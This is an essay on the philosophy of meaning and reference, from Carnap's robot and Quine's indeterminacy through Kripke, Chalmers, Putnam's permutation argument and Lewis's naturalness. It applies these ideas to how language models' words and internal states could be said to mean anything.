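Structure analysis follows the same two stages by calculation. From the blueprint and the laws of physics, the investigator might derive that the robot affirms a certain predicate exactly when the object at A is red, and denies it exactly when the object is clearly some other colour. Results like this give a basic vocabulary $V$. The investigator then considers every description $D$ that the robot could receive in this vocabulary, and tries to find properties $G_1$ and $G_2$ such that, for a new predicate $P$,

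$$\text{the robot affirms } P \iff D \text{ implies } G_1, \qquad \text{the robot denies } P \iff D \text{ implies } G_2$$

The boundary of the word's meaning then lies somewhere between $G_1$ and $G_2$. Carnap considered this method more powerful than questioning because it can give a general and sometimes complete answer. Questioning always leaves some cases untried.

The calculation can cover things that don't exist, such as a unicorn at A, because the robot's workings don't depend on any fact of zoology. Things that the laws of physics rule out are harder to cover. Carnap's example is liquid iron at 60 °F (about 16 °C). To show that the robot's iron cogwheels won't melt, the investigator needs the law that iron is solid at that temperature. Adding the premise that someone presents liquid iron at A produces a contradiction, from which any answer follows. The investigator can avoid the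 contradiction by supposing instead that someone presents a card at B describing liquid iron at 60 °F. The premise is then about a card, and the robot draws logical conclusions from the description on it. If it concludes that a predicate applies, then the predicate's intension includes liquid iron at 60 °F.

A language model's weights are better than a blueprint, because they determine its response to every prompt. But running a copy of the model on a prompt is still the behaviouristic method. Structure analysis would require a general result about how the weights produce answers, such as "it says yes exactly when the description implies $G_1$". Researchers have only begun to find such results, mostly in small networks such as those trained on board games. Even in structure analysis, Carnap used the robot's insides only to predict its answers. On his definition, two robots that would always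 give the same answers mean the same by their words, even if their wiring is different.

### A language model as the robot

Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, puts a language model in the robot's place. He starts from the modern definition of an intension. If $W$ is the set of possible worlds and $D$ the set of individuals, then the intension of a one-place predicate $P$ is a function

$$I_P : W \to \mathcal{P}(D)$$

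where $\mathcal{P}(D)$ is the set of all subsets of $D$. For a relation between $k$ individuals, the function gives a set of ordered lists of length $k$. Allen implements the function with a prompt that contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual. The model then states whether the individual falls under the concept.

Allen had tried the method on real data in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*. He took the definitions from the International Astronomical Union, which redefined "planet", and from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who proposed a revised concept of "woman" for use in social criticism. He took the descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The procedure could classify well, and the model's stated reasons helped to find faults in the definitions or the data. He wanted to help people who want to improve concepts see what a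 new definition would include.

Carnap's robot receives only a predicate at C, but Allen's model also receives a definition, so its answers mainly test whether it can apply someone else's definition. To find out what the model itself means by "horse", an investigator should leave the definition out. Each answer also covers a range of possible worlds, because a short text about a horned animal usually omits its ancestry, its blood and the weather.

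Suppose that an investigator wants to know what a model means by "horse", and considers four hypotheses. By "horse" the model may mean:

- an animal whose parents are horses (descent);
- an animal that looks like a horse and has no horn (looks);
- an animal that looks like a horse, with or without a single horn (horse or unicorn);
- anything that looks like a horse and has no horn, alive or not (shape).

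If nothing in the actual world fits any of the last four descriptions in the table, these hypotheses differ about the described cases but not about anything that exists.

| Described case | Descent | Looks | Horse or unicorn | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mare, born of horses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An animal like a horse but with one horn, from a line unrelated to horses | no | no | yes | no |
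| A foal of two horses that surgeons have altered to look exactly like a cow | yes | no | no | no |
| An animal on another planet that looks exactly like a horse but is unrelated to any | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A machine that nobody can tell from a horse by looking | no | no | no | yes |

No two columns are the same, so the five answers can eliminate at least three of the four hypotheses. The ordinary mare doesn't help distinguish them, although most evidence about how people use "horse" comes from cases like it. If the model accepts the mare, the altered foal and the animal from another planet, and rejects the other two, all four hypotheses are false. The investigator would need a new hypothesis, perhaps that either descent or looks is enough.

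Five questions with three possible answers each allow only $3^5 = 243$ patterns of answers, but there are infinitely many possible intensions. Many rival intensions will therefore match the winning one on all five questions, including "animal whose parents are horses, or goblin". A question about a goblin would eliminate that one. But "horse stage" and "undetached horse part" pass these five tests and any others of the same form, for the same reason that pointing couldn't rule out Quine's rabbit stages and rabbit parts.

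### Quine's answer

Carnap sent Quine a copy of his paper, as he mentions in a letter of September 1955 in Carnap and Creath's collection. Quine's published answer is a single paragraph in *Word and Object*, after his definition of stimulus meaning. He accepted that Carnap's questions distinguish "unicorn" from "goblin", but claimed that stimulus meaning does too, since some patterns of light would prompt a speaker to say yes to "Unicorn?" and no to "Goblin?", even if no such pattern ever occurs.

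Quine objected that Carnap's linguist has to decide which words may appear in the descriptions. "Unicorn", for example, would be no use in a description meant to test "unicorn". More importantly, Carnap's linguist has to know some of the language before he can ask anything, because he asks the speaker to consider an imaginary situation. Quine's linguist instead judges what a speaker would say if stimulated in a certain way. Quine allowed that his own linguist would gladly use Carnap's questions as a shortcut once he knew enough of the language to ask them, but he doesn't know enough at the start of radical translation, when he first hears "gavagai".

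Suppose the linguist thinks Karl's word for a white patch means "horn". Karl will apply "Pferd" to a horse with a white patch on its forehead, so the linguist will write "horse or unicorn" in the dictionary. Carnap has an adequate reply, because the linguist can check the word for "horn" by pointing at goats and cows, which is the purpose of input A. The reply is weaker where pointing doesn't help. Carnap assumed that the linguist can tell which thing Karl is applying a word to, but anyone who points at a horse also points at a stage of it. Quine ended his paragraph by noting that his theory deals primarily with sentences and Carnap's with terms, where the rabbit problem arises.

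Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, reports that Quine took Carnap's paper as a serious challenge and that the indeterminacy argument was partly a response to it. He says Carnap's method assumes fixed meanings for the basic vocabulary. If someone reassigns what those words refer to and makes compensating changes elsewhere, every answer stays the same. This objection applies especially to a text-only language model because it has no input A. All its questions arrive through B and C, and the investigator has to assume that the English words in them have their usual meanings.

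Quine also doubted that anyone can separate what a word means from what everybody believes about the things it applies to. Carnap's robot draws conclusions only from the card, but a person or a language model may also draw on background knowledge. If Karl refuses to apply "iron" to a liquid at 60 °F, he may be relying on what the word means or on the belief that iron is never liquid at that temperature. Quine thought there was no real difference between the two, and that "even historical clairvoyance" would not reveal one.

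One of Quine's own examples shows that described cases can do better here than stimulations. An explorer calls a mountain seen from Tibet "Everest" and one seen from Nepal "Gaurisanker", and then discovers that they are the same mountain. From then on the two names have the same stimulus meaning for him, although, as Quine says, he learned something about geography and not about words. Carnap's linguist could still ask him to suppose that his surveys were wrong and there are two mountains after all. He would presumably apply one name to each. A detailed enough description specifies what the speaker should assume, so his answer depends less on his background beliefs and more on the words of the description.

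### Plus, quus and mistakes

If a word means whatever a speaker is disposed to apply it to, then a speaker who is disposed to make a mistake isn't mistaken. Saul Kripke built a famous argument on this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

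$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All the person's earlier sums fit both addition and quus. If "plus" meant quus, the right answer now is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition, not how anyone could find out which function the person meant.

An obvious answer, following Carnap's method, is that the person was already disposed to say 125 before doing the sum. Kripke raised three objections. First, people have only finitely many dispositions of this kind, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, whereas addition covers all numbers. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, so on a purely dispositional view, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly computing some other function. Third, what a person meant by "plus" is supposed to determine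 what they *ought* to answer, while a disposition determines only what they will answer.

Language models make the first two difficulties easy to see. A model with a limit of 4,096 tokens has no disposition about a sum too long to fit, and its dispositions on shorter sums include its errors as well as its correct answers. An investigator can list those errors but can't tell from the list whether the model is adding with mistakes or correctly computing a different function.

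Chalmers gives a similar example, in which someone miscalculates and accepts "36 + 27 = 73", and might do so whatever possible case we describe. If so, the sentence is analytic for them by Carnap's definition, though it is false. To fix this, Chalmers replaces what a speaker would say about a case with what they would say after reasoning ideally. He admits that this gives up Carnap's hope of defining meaning by observable tests, unless somebody can find a test for ideal reasoning.

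Kripke also considered appealing to ideal conditions, but thought it circular. To count 73 as a lapse, we need to know that the person was trying to add. If they meant some other function, 73 might be the ideal answer. Chalmers doesn't decide whether meaning explains ideal reasoning or the reverse. He says only that we have some prior grasp of what people should say, and can use it to clarify what they mean. This is enough for a linguist to discount Karl's slips, but it doesn't answer the sceptic.

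### Chalmers's defence of Carnap

The repaired account lets Chalmers answer the most influential argument of "Two Dogmas". Quine had claimed that people can hold any statement true whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that they can also give up any statement. Many readers concluded that analytic truths don't exist. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that someone can give up a sentence either by admitting it was false or by changing what its words mean, and that only the first would count against its being analytic. Quine could still ask how to tell the two apart.

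Chalmers answers with the example of Fred, who believes that all bachelors are untidy. Someone shows Fred evidence of a tidy, unmarried man of 25, and Fred says, "He's no bachelor!", explaining that bachelors must be over 30. To determine whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor", Chalmers asks what Fred would have said before he had this evidence, if someone had merely described such a man. If Fred would have denied that the man was a bachelor, he always had an unusual concept. If he would have called the man a bachelor, and he is reasoning properly throughout, the meaning has changed.

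Chalmers also states the test in terms of credences. Let $Cr_1$ be Fred's credences before he learns the evidence $E$, and $Cr_2$ his credences afterwards. If Fred is fully rational, $E$ is everything he learns, and the sentence $S$ keeps its content, then

$$Cr_2(S) = Cr_1(S \mid E)$$

If Fred is rational and violates this equation, he has changed what $S$ means. This version needs no list of complete possible worlds and doesn't assume the notion of analyticity that Quine rejected. A follower of Quine could reply that people have good and bad reasons for changing how they use words, as they do for changing beliefs, and that rationality may govern both kinds of change together.

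It is usually too late to ask Fred the earlier question, but an investigator can always ask it of a language model by going back to the same weights and the text from before the evidence, and describing the tidy man as a hypothetical case. The answer would still show only whether the model's use of the word had changed. A change in the model's answer might come from poor reasoning, and Chalmers's test assumes that we can tell when reasoning is good.

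Chalmers also repairs the test for words that name natural substances. On Kripke's account, "water" picks out H₂O in every possible world, even for speakers who know no chemistry and so couldn't tell the linguist that it picks out H₂O in a described case. Chalmers has the linguist ask such speakers to suppose that the liquid in the actual oceans and lakes is a different substance, XYZ. They would then plausibly say that water is XYZ. Their answers recover something like Carnap's intension, provided the question is about what the actual world might turn out to be, not what might have happened instead.

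### Words that no possible case can separate

A closed figure with straight sides is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Every such figure has as many angles as sides, so "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible world. Describing a possible figure, as Carnap describes a unicorn, therefore cannot reveal a difference between the two words. Carnap defines two expressions as synonymous for a speaker when they have the same intension, so on his account "triangular" and "trilateral" are synonyms, even though one is about angles and the other about sides.

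The same difficulty affects beliefs, as Perry's point about mathematical knowledge showed. Let $B$ be the set of worlds that a person's beliefs leave open, and count the person as believing a proposition $p$ if $p$ is true in all of them:

$$\text{the person believes } p \iff B \subseteq p$$

Every necessary truth passes this test, even a theorem that nobody has proved. And if $p$ implies $q$, then $p \subseteq q$, so anyone who believes $p$ also believes $q$. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Neither people's beliefs nor a language model's answers follow this pattern.

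Real speakers don't give ideal answers, which partly helps Carnap. Someone who reads a long description of a figure may notice that it is trilateral but not that it is triangular. The speaker's actual dispositions then distinguish "trilateral" from "triangular", but only by treating an oversight as a difference in meaning. Chalmers's appeal to ideal reasoning removes the oversight, but it also makes the words synonyms again. It is hard to see how any choice of possible cases could avoid both results.

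Carnap had proposed a stricter test in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), which compares how expressions are built as well as what they apply to. A zigzag of three strokes has three sides but only two angles, so "angle" and "side" have different intensions. "Having three angles" and "having three sides" therefore contain parts that differ in meaning, even if the whole phrases always apply to the same closed figures. The test works for phrases with parts and for words that clearly abbreviate such phrases, but it can't separate two simple words that apply to the same things in every possible world. It also requires the investigator to know how a speaker puts a meaning together, and the investigator can't learn this from yes and no answers to described cases.

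### Defining a word and applying it

Carnap's linguist also relies on people being consistent. After Karl gives a few sensible answers about horses and unicorns, the linguist can reasonably expect him to handle the next case in the usual way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models justify the same expectation. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept, much as an intension sorts possible cases. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, systematic ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

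Because of this order, a short exam can be enough to test whether a person understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any human who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone but its interpretation is still incorrect ($f \neq f^*$). The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

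The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked each model to define every concept, then classify examples, produce its own, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The error rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

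| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the authors doubled that error rate so a model guessing at random would score 1. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said the word didn't rhyme. When models had to give correct classifications as well as a correct definition to be credited with a concept, their later performance was only modestly better.

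These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. The comparison with people is also largely assumed. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no human who understood the concept would make, but they judged this qualitatively. Some of the labels are debatable too, because experts had to decide which psychological biases appeared in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

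If a model defines "slant rhyme" correctly but misapplies it, we have to decide which of these dispositions should fix what it means by the term. Carnap's definition gives more weight to how the model applies the term, so the model would mean something slightly odd by it. The model could instead mean what English speakers mean and make mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to tell a consistent but unusual concept from an incoherent one. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. Halving their scores, which they again doubled, gives contradiction rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

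The two models had similar classification error rates, about 27% and 24%. GPT-4o's answers don't fit any single intension, because it wrote text as an example of a concept and then judged that the same text fell outside it. DeepSeek-R1's answers better fit a stable but unusual concept, though a model may choose easy examples when it writes its own. Carnap's linguist could have distinguished inconsistent answers from an unusual concept by asking Karl to draw a "Pferd" and later showing him the drawing.

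The paper's more general test is harder to interpret. Models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both those answers and some deliberately wrong ones. In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered "third cousins", and graded that answer as incorrect. Overall, about 31% of the grades were wrong. The paper describes this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own errors. But Gemini 2.0 had one of the worst scores on this test (43%) and one of the best for consistency about its own examples (under 5% contradictions). The test probably also measures how well a model can write a subtly wrong answer on request and spot it later.

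The five questions about horses depend on the same assumption as an exam. They single out one of four hypotheses, which the investigator chose because a person might plausibly mean them. Quine said that linguists prefer the translation "rabbit" to "rabbit part" because they expect other people to be like us. Extending that expectation to a language model requires separate evidence, which a few well-chosen unicorn cases won't provide.

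## Exchanging what every word refers to

Carnap's linguist can ask Karl about only a few cases. Suppose instead that the linguist knew, for every sentence of Karl's language and every possible world, whether the sentence is true in that world. The linguist could then reject "horse or unicorn" as the dictionary entry for "Pferd", but could not reject an entry on which "Pferd" applies to cherries, provided that the rest of the dictionary changed to match. Putnam proved this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by extending an idea from Quine's "Ontological Relativity" (1969).

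### Proxies for cats

A proxy function pairs every object with a proxy and never gives two objects the same one. Each name then refers to the proxy of its old referent, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. In one of Quine's examples, "Tabitha" refers to the whole cosmos minus a certain cat, instead of to the cat, and "is asleep" applies to anything that is the cosmos minus a sleeper. "Tabitha is asleep" is still true exactly when the cat is asleep, so the same sights prompt people to say it.

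The linguist who translated "gavagai" as "rabbit part" also had to retranslate "is the same as" and the plural. A proxy function requires neither change, because two objects are identical exactly when their proxies are, and there are as many proxies as objects. It also avoids Gareth Evans's objection about the brown rabbit with a white foot. The function reinterprets "white" by the same rule as "rabbit", so "white rabbit" applies only to the proxies of white rabbits.

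Because such reinterpretations are easy to construct, Quine called the indeterminacy of what words refer to "trivial and indisputable". He thought the controversial claim was that whole sentences have conflicting translations. Proxy functions show that we can pair another person's words with our own in many ways, but they don't establish Quine's assumption that reference is only a matter of such pairing.

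### The construction in every possible world

Let $D$ be a set of individuals, and assume for now that all of them exist in every world. An interpretation $I$ gives each name $a$ a referent $I(a)$, and gives each predicate $P$ an extension $I_w(P)$ in each world $w$. Let $\pi$ be a permutation of $D$, a rule that sends every individual to an individual so that each one is the image of exactly one. A second interpretation, $J$, uses the images:

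$$J(a) = \pi(I(a)), \qquad J_w(P) = \{\pi(d) : d \in I_w(P)\}$$

For a relation such as "is on", $J$ replaces both members of each pair with their images. The simplest sentences consist of a name and a predicate, and for these

$$\begin{aligned} Pa \text{ is true in } w \text{ under } J &\iff \pi(I(a)) \in J_w(P) \\ &\iff I(a) \in I_w(P) \\ &\iff Pa \text{ is true in } w \text{ under } I \end{aligned}$$

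The middle step holds because no two individuals have the same image, so if $\pi(I(a))$ is the image of something in the old extension, that thing must be $I(a)$. The same reasoning works for relations.

Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. If "Something is $P$" is true under $I$, some individual $d$ is in the old extension of $P$, so $\pi(d)$ is in the new extension and the sentence is true under $J$. Conversely, any individual in the new extension is the image of one in the old extension, so if the sentence is true under $J$, it is true under $I$. "Everything is $P$" also keeps its truth value, because every individual is the image of some individual. The same reasoning extends step by step to longer sentences if a variable that stood for $d$ under $I$ stands for $\pi(d)$ under $J$.

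For example, suppose the only individuals are Tabitha, Big Ben and a dog called Rex. The permutation sends Tabitha to Big Ben, Big Ben to Rex, and Rex to Tabitha. So under $J$, "Tabitha" refers to Big Ben, "Big Ben" refers to Rex, and "Rex" refers to Tabitha.

| | $w_1$ under $I$ | $w_1$ under $J$ | $w_2$ under $I$ | $w_2$ under $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wet" applies to | Tabitha | Big Ben | Big Ben, Rex | Rex, Tabitha |
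| "Tabitha is wet" | true | true | false | false |
| "Big Ben is wet" | false | false | true | true |
| "Rex is wet" | false | false | true | true |
| "Something is wet" | true | true | true | true |
| "Everything is wet" | false | false | false | false |
| "Something is wet that might have been dry" | true | true | true | true |

The last sentence compares what a thing is like in one world with what the same thing is like in another. Logicians call this quantifying into "possibly". Putnam's own proof chooses a permutation separately for each world, and this can change the truth value of such a sentence. Suppose we exchange Tabitha with Big Ben only in $w_2$. "Wet" then applies only to Tabitha in $w_1$, and to Tabitha and Rex in $w_2$. The last sentence was true in $w_1$ because Tabitha is dry in $w_2$, but it is now false in $w_1$ because "wet" applies to Tabitha in both worlds.

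For sentences of this kind, we must therefore use the same permutation in all worlds. The construction above does this, which is why its last row doesn't change. Each individual has the same image in $w_1$ and $w_2$, so a comparison between the two worlds gives the same result for the image as for the individual.

The assumption that the same things exist in every world is harder to drop. If Tabitha exists in some world without Big Ben, then "there is" has to range over images too, so we have to reinterpret "exists" along with "wet". If we insist that "exists" keep its meaning, the permutation can exchange two things only if they exist in exactly the same worlds, which rules out most exchanges of cats with cherries. It doesn't rule out another of Quine's examples, in which "Tabitha" refers to the set whose only member is Tabitha. On the usual view, the set exists in exactly the worlds where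 she does, so we can exchange every ordinary thing with its set.

### Cats on mats and cherries on trees

Putnam illustrates his theorem with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He defines two new properties, being a cat\* and being a mat\*, and lets "cat" and "mat" stand for them. "Is on" keeps its usual meaning.

| Kind of world | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
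| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false, as no cherry can be on a quark |

The sentence has its usual truth value in every world. The actual world is of the first kind, so "cat" applies to cherries in it. The definitions guarantee the usual truth value only for this sentence, and "Some cats have fur" would be false unless "fur" were reinterpreted too. Putnam's theorem covers the whole language. It requires only that at least one predicate apply to some things and not to others in at least one world.

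The cat\* example also has the weakness of permutations that vary between worlds. Many philosophers think that a cat could not have existed without being a cat. But a cherry that is a cat\* in the actual world would not be a cat\* if some cat were still on a mat but no cherry were on a tree. The example is therefore less robust than the single permutation in the table of wet things.

Putnam adds that we can choose a permutation that keeps certain referents fixed, such as sensations. For a language model, we could keep every string of text fixed. The model's remarks about spelling would then still be about spelling, while its remarks about animals could be about almost anything. Permutations are enough for this kind of argument, though PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that other versions use deeper theorems of logic. Quine used one of these, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, to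 argue that we could reinterpret our whole scientific theory as being only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### What possible cases can fix

Evidence about possible cases can therefore fix at most the intensions of whole sentences, not of the words in them. Karl's answers to Carnap's linguist are verdicts on whole sentences too. Carnap seemed to get further because the linguist asks about one word at a time, as in "Is that a Pferd?" If "that" refers to the image of the animal Karl is looking at, and "Pferd" applies to the images of horses, the right answer is still yes.

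The argument affects belief less than it first appears to. Under both interpretations in the table of wet things, "Tabitha is wet" is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$, so it expresses the same proposition, $\{w_1\}$. If beliefs are attitudes to sets of possible worlds, exchanging the referents of all our words does not change anyone's beliefs. In a passage that Putnam quotes, Quine suggested that we may care mainly about whether sentences are true, and not about what their terms refer to.

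This position runs into trouble when we need finer distinctions. To tell mathematical truths apart, we might build propositions out of parts that correspond to words. A belief about Tabitha then differs from a belief about Big Ben even if the two are true in the same worlds, and the permutation leaves open which of them someone has.

Putnam didn't think we should accept the result. Abbott and Hauser (1995) explain in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* that he meant the argument to refute the view that the world consists of a fixed collection of mind-independent objects to which our words somehow correspond. He held instead that objects exist only within a scheme of description, where it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, compared the argument to a proof that there are no people. He was certain that it contained a mistake and thought the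 only question was where the mistake lay.

### Causes and more theory

A natural reply is that Karl's word "Tabitha" comes from his dealings with a cat, not a clock tower. Hartry Field proposed that reference is a physical relation, probably a complicated causal one, that science could discover. The interpretation $J$ would then be false because "Tabitha" does not have that relation to Big Ben.

Putnam replied that the word "causes" can also be reinterpreted. Suppose Karl accepts the sentence "Names refer to the things that cause people to use them". Under $J$, "causes" relates Big Ben to the name "Tabitha" whenever the cat really caused someone to use the name. The sentence is therefore true under $J$, as is every sentence that was true before. Putnam describes the causal theory as "just adding more theory", in a passage that Abbott and Hauser quote.

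Putnam gives the same reply elsewhere to the objection that a machine could identify a cat by examining it, but would need to know whether a cherry is on a tree somewhere to identify a cat\*. He says that "examines" can be reinterpreted too. He also argues that evolution doesn't settle which interpretation is correct. Creatures survive if enough of their beliefs of the form "If I do this, I will get that" are true, and those beliefs have the same truth values under both interpretations. Training a language model doesn't settle it either, because training rewards the model for its outputs, not for what the words in them refer to.

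Lewis answers that Putnam has confused two requirements. A causal theorist requires a correct interpretation to give each word a referent to which the word really has the right causal relation. Making the sentence "Reference is causal" true is a different requirement, which the causal theorist doesn't impose. $J$ fails the causal theorist's requirement, whatever referent it gives the word "causes".

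Putnam could ask what makes causation determine reference, rather than another relation, causation\*, that would make $J$ correct. If the answer is that it just does, he calls that a magical theory of reference. Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in each answer refer to, and that by the rules of debate the person answering never wins. But that person may still be right. Digestion depended on enzymes before anyone had a word for them, and on Lewis's view reference can also depend on something nobody has stipulated. He rejects Putnam's principle that "we interpret our languages or nothing does".

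Lewis seems to have the stronger argument, but it shows only that some causal theory could be true, and finding one is difficult. Putnam points out that the main cause of his beliefs about electrons is probably textbooks, yet his word "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. For a text-only language model, this problem arises with every word. "Horse" also applies to horses that have never affected anyone who uses the word, including horses not yet born. A causal theory therefore has to add that the word covers everything of the same kind as the horses people have met. But everything resembles everything else in some respect, so the theory must also specify which resemblances make something the same kind.

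### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis's own solution is that some classes make better referents than others. The better ones, which he calls natural, reflect real similarities in the world, while most classes are arbitrary collections. Naturalness is a matter of degree. In his examples, the class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Others are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from physics. The chain for "cat" is very long, but he thinks the chains for arbitrary classes are far longer.

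According to Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making the speaker's theory true with assigning natural referents. $I$ and $J$ make exactly the same sentences true, so the choice between them depends on naturalness. For an arbitrary permutation of many things, the only way to say what "wet" applies to under $J$ may be to define "wet" in the ordinary way and then list every exchange. $J$ is therefore much less natural than $I$, and Lewis's account favours $I$.

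Putnam had considered a simpler version of this reply, that being a cat concerns only the animal while being a cat\* also concerns distant cherries. He showed that someone who starts with "cat\*", "mat\*", "cherry\*" and "tree\*" can reverse the definitions, using the same three kinds of world to define "cat", so that being a cat then depends on what other things are doing. Lewis can still favour one set of definitions by measuring them all from physics, whichever words a speaker starts with. This commits him to an objective ranking of properties, which Putnam called "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists profess to discover such a ranking, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should accept it.

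Naturalness works less well against more orderly exchanges. "The cosmos minus a cat" is only one step longer than "a cat", so naturalness favours cats over Quine's proxy only slightly. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. His theory therefore rules out the interpretation involving cherries but does little to solve the problem of "gavagai".

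His constraint would apply to a language model as much as to Karl, because it concerns the things referred to and not the speaker. Even a text-only model's word "cat" would fit cats better than cherries. But naturalness alone wouldn't rule out interpreting the model's sentences as being about the content of well-informed writing. To rule that out, we would also have to weigh how well each interpretation fits the model's output. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis explained that he thought it better to begin with what a speaker believes and wants, and derive the meanings of words from that. He expected this approach to face the same problem and to have the same solution.

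### Reading content from connections alone

Inspecting a network's internal states doesn't by itself rule out the exchange. If an activation pattern accompanies the word "cat", $J$ can pair that pattern with cherries as easily as it pairs the word with them. But perhaps the relations between a network's internal states match the relations between the things they represent. If the state for 4 resembles the state for 9 more than the state for 0, and the numerals resemble each other in the same way, then most ways of reassigning what the states represent would break the match.

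Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's connections alone reveal what its units represent. Lässig was interested in consciousness. A file of bits can be a picture under one decoding scheme and music under another, but the brain state of someone seeing a red square presumably can't also be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig defined the ambiguity of a representation $R$ as the conditional entropy $H(I \mid R)$, which measures how much uncertainty about its interpretation $I$ remains once we know $R$. It is zero if $R$ leaves only one possible interpretation.

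Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each network has ten output units, one for each digit, and each output unit has 50 incoming connections of various strengths. Lässig shuffled the output units so that their positions did not indicate their digits, then made a ten-by-ten table of how similar each unit's connections were to those of every other unit. To identify the units, a program compared this table with an average table from five other networks whose units had known labels. It tried all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orderings of the units and chose the one that matched the average table most closely.

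Lässig also trained a second kind of network, a decoder, on the similarity tables of 800 labelled networks and used it to identify which digit a unit stood for. The table gives the share of correct identifications, where random guessing would get 10%. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training.

| How the digit networks were trained | Matching the tables | Trained decoder |
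|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 10% |
| Standard training | 38% | about 25% |
| Training with dropout | 100% | about 75% |

The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so one couldn't tell from their accuracy how distinctive their internal relations were. The decoder did much worse when it was given only one unit's similarities to the others instead of the whole table. Matching also worked between networks with different numbers of hidden units.

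When Lässig used only two output units from the dropout networks, matching them was no better than guessing. Two units have only one similarity between them, and exchanging the units doesn't change it. This is a small instance of Putnam's problem, in which a permutation cannot be ruled out because it preserves all the relations. With ten units, the relations were irregular enough that no wrong ordering fitted as well as the right one.

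In another experiment, the decoder estimated how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in distance for networks with standard training and 70% for those with dropout. Pixels at the left and right edges can be equally far from the centre, so accurate estimates wouldn't show that the connections distinguish left from right.

The perfect score for dropout networks rules out millions of ways of assigning ten digits to ten units. But Lässig assumed that each unit stands for a different digit, and took the labels from networks whose training was already known. If we replaced the ten labels on those reference networks with the names of ten cities, using "Vienna" for "3", the program would make the same comparisons and identify the Vienna unit with 100% accuracy. It would do equally well with labels for the number three, the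 written numeral "3" or the images that people call threes. The program detects that a unit has the same role in one network as a labelled unit has in others.

Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a context, including the dataset, the architecture and the kind of content to look for, but considers this a practical limitation. In support, Lässig reports that a decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy, from a dropout network's connections, whether the network had learned digits or clothing. That decoder also chose between two labels the experimenter had supplied. A decoder trained on many more kinds of network would have more labels to choose from, but we could still exchange them all.

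Lässig also argues that the method discovers structure in the networks, whereas a convention for reading image files imposes it. This is true of the pattern of similarities, but M. H. A. Newman pointed out in 1928 that any large enough collection of things has some relations with a given structure. Lewis credits this argument with anticipating Putnam's. If we can choose any relations we like, we can find some between ten cities that match the table of similarities exactly. To prefer the digits to the cities, we have to either say, as Lewis would, that real resemblance between shapes counts and an invented relation between cities doesn't, or point to the images the network was trained on.

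## Two models with the same behaviour and different training histories

If the images a network learned from can determine what its states represent, then two networks that are identical inside could represent different things because they learned from different sources. Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) argues that something like this is true of people.

### Water on two planets

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. The people in the story know no chemistry, so they can't tell the two liquids apart, and they say the same things about "water" on both planets. Yet we can truly say "There is no water on Twin Earth", as Mandelkern and Linzen explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), and people there can truly say the same about Earth. The word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on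 Twin Earth. On Putnam's view, chemists discovered what "water" had applied to all along, whereas Carnap thought they had redefined the word when they adopted the formula.

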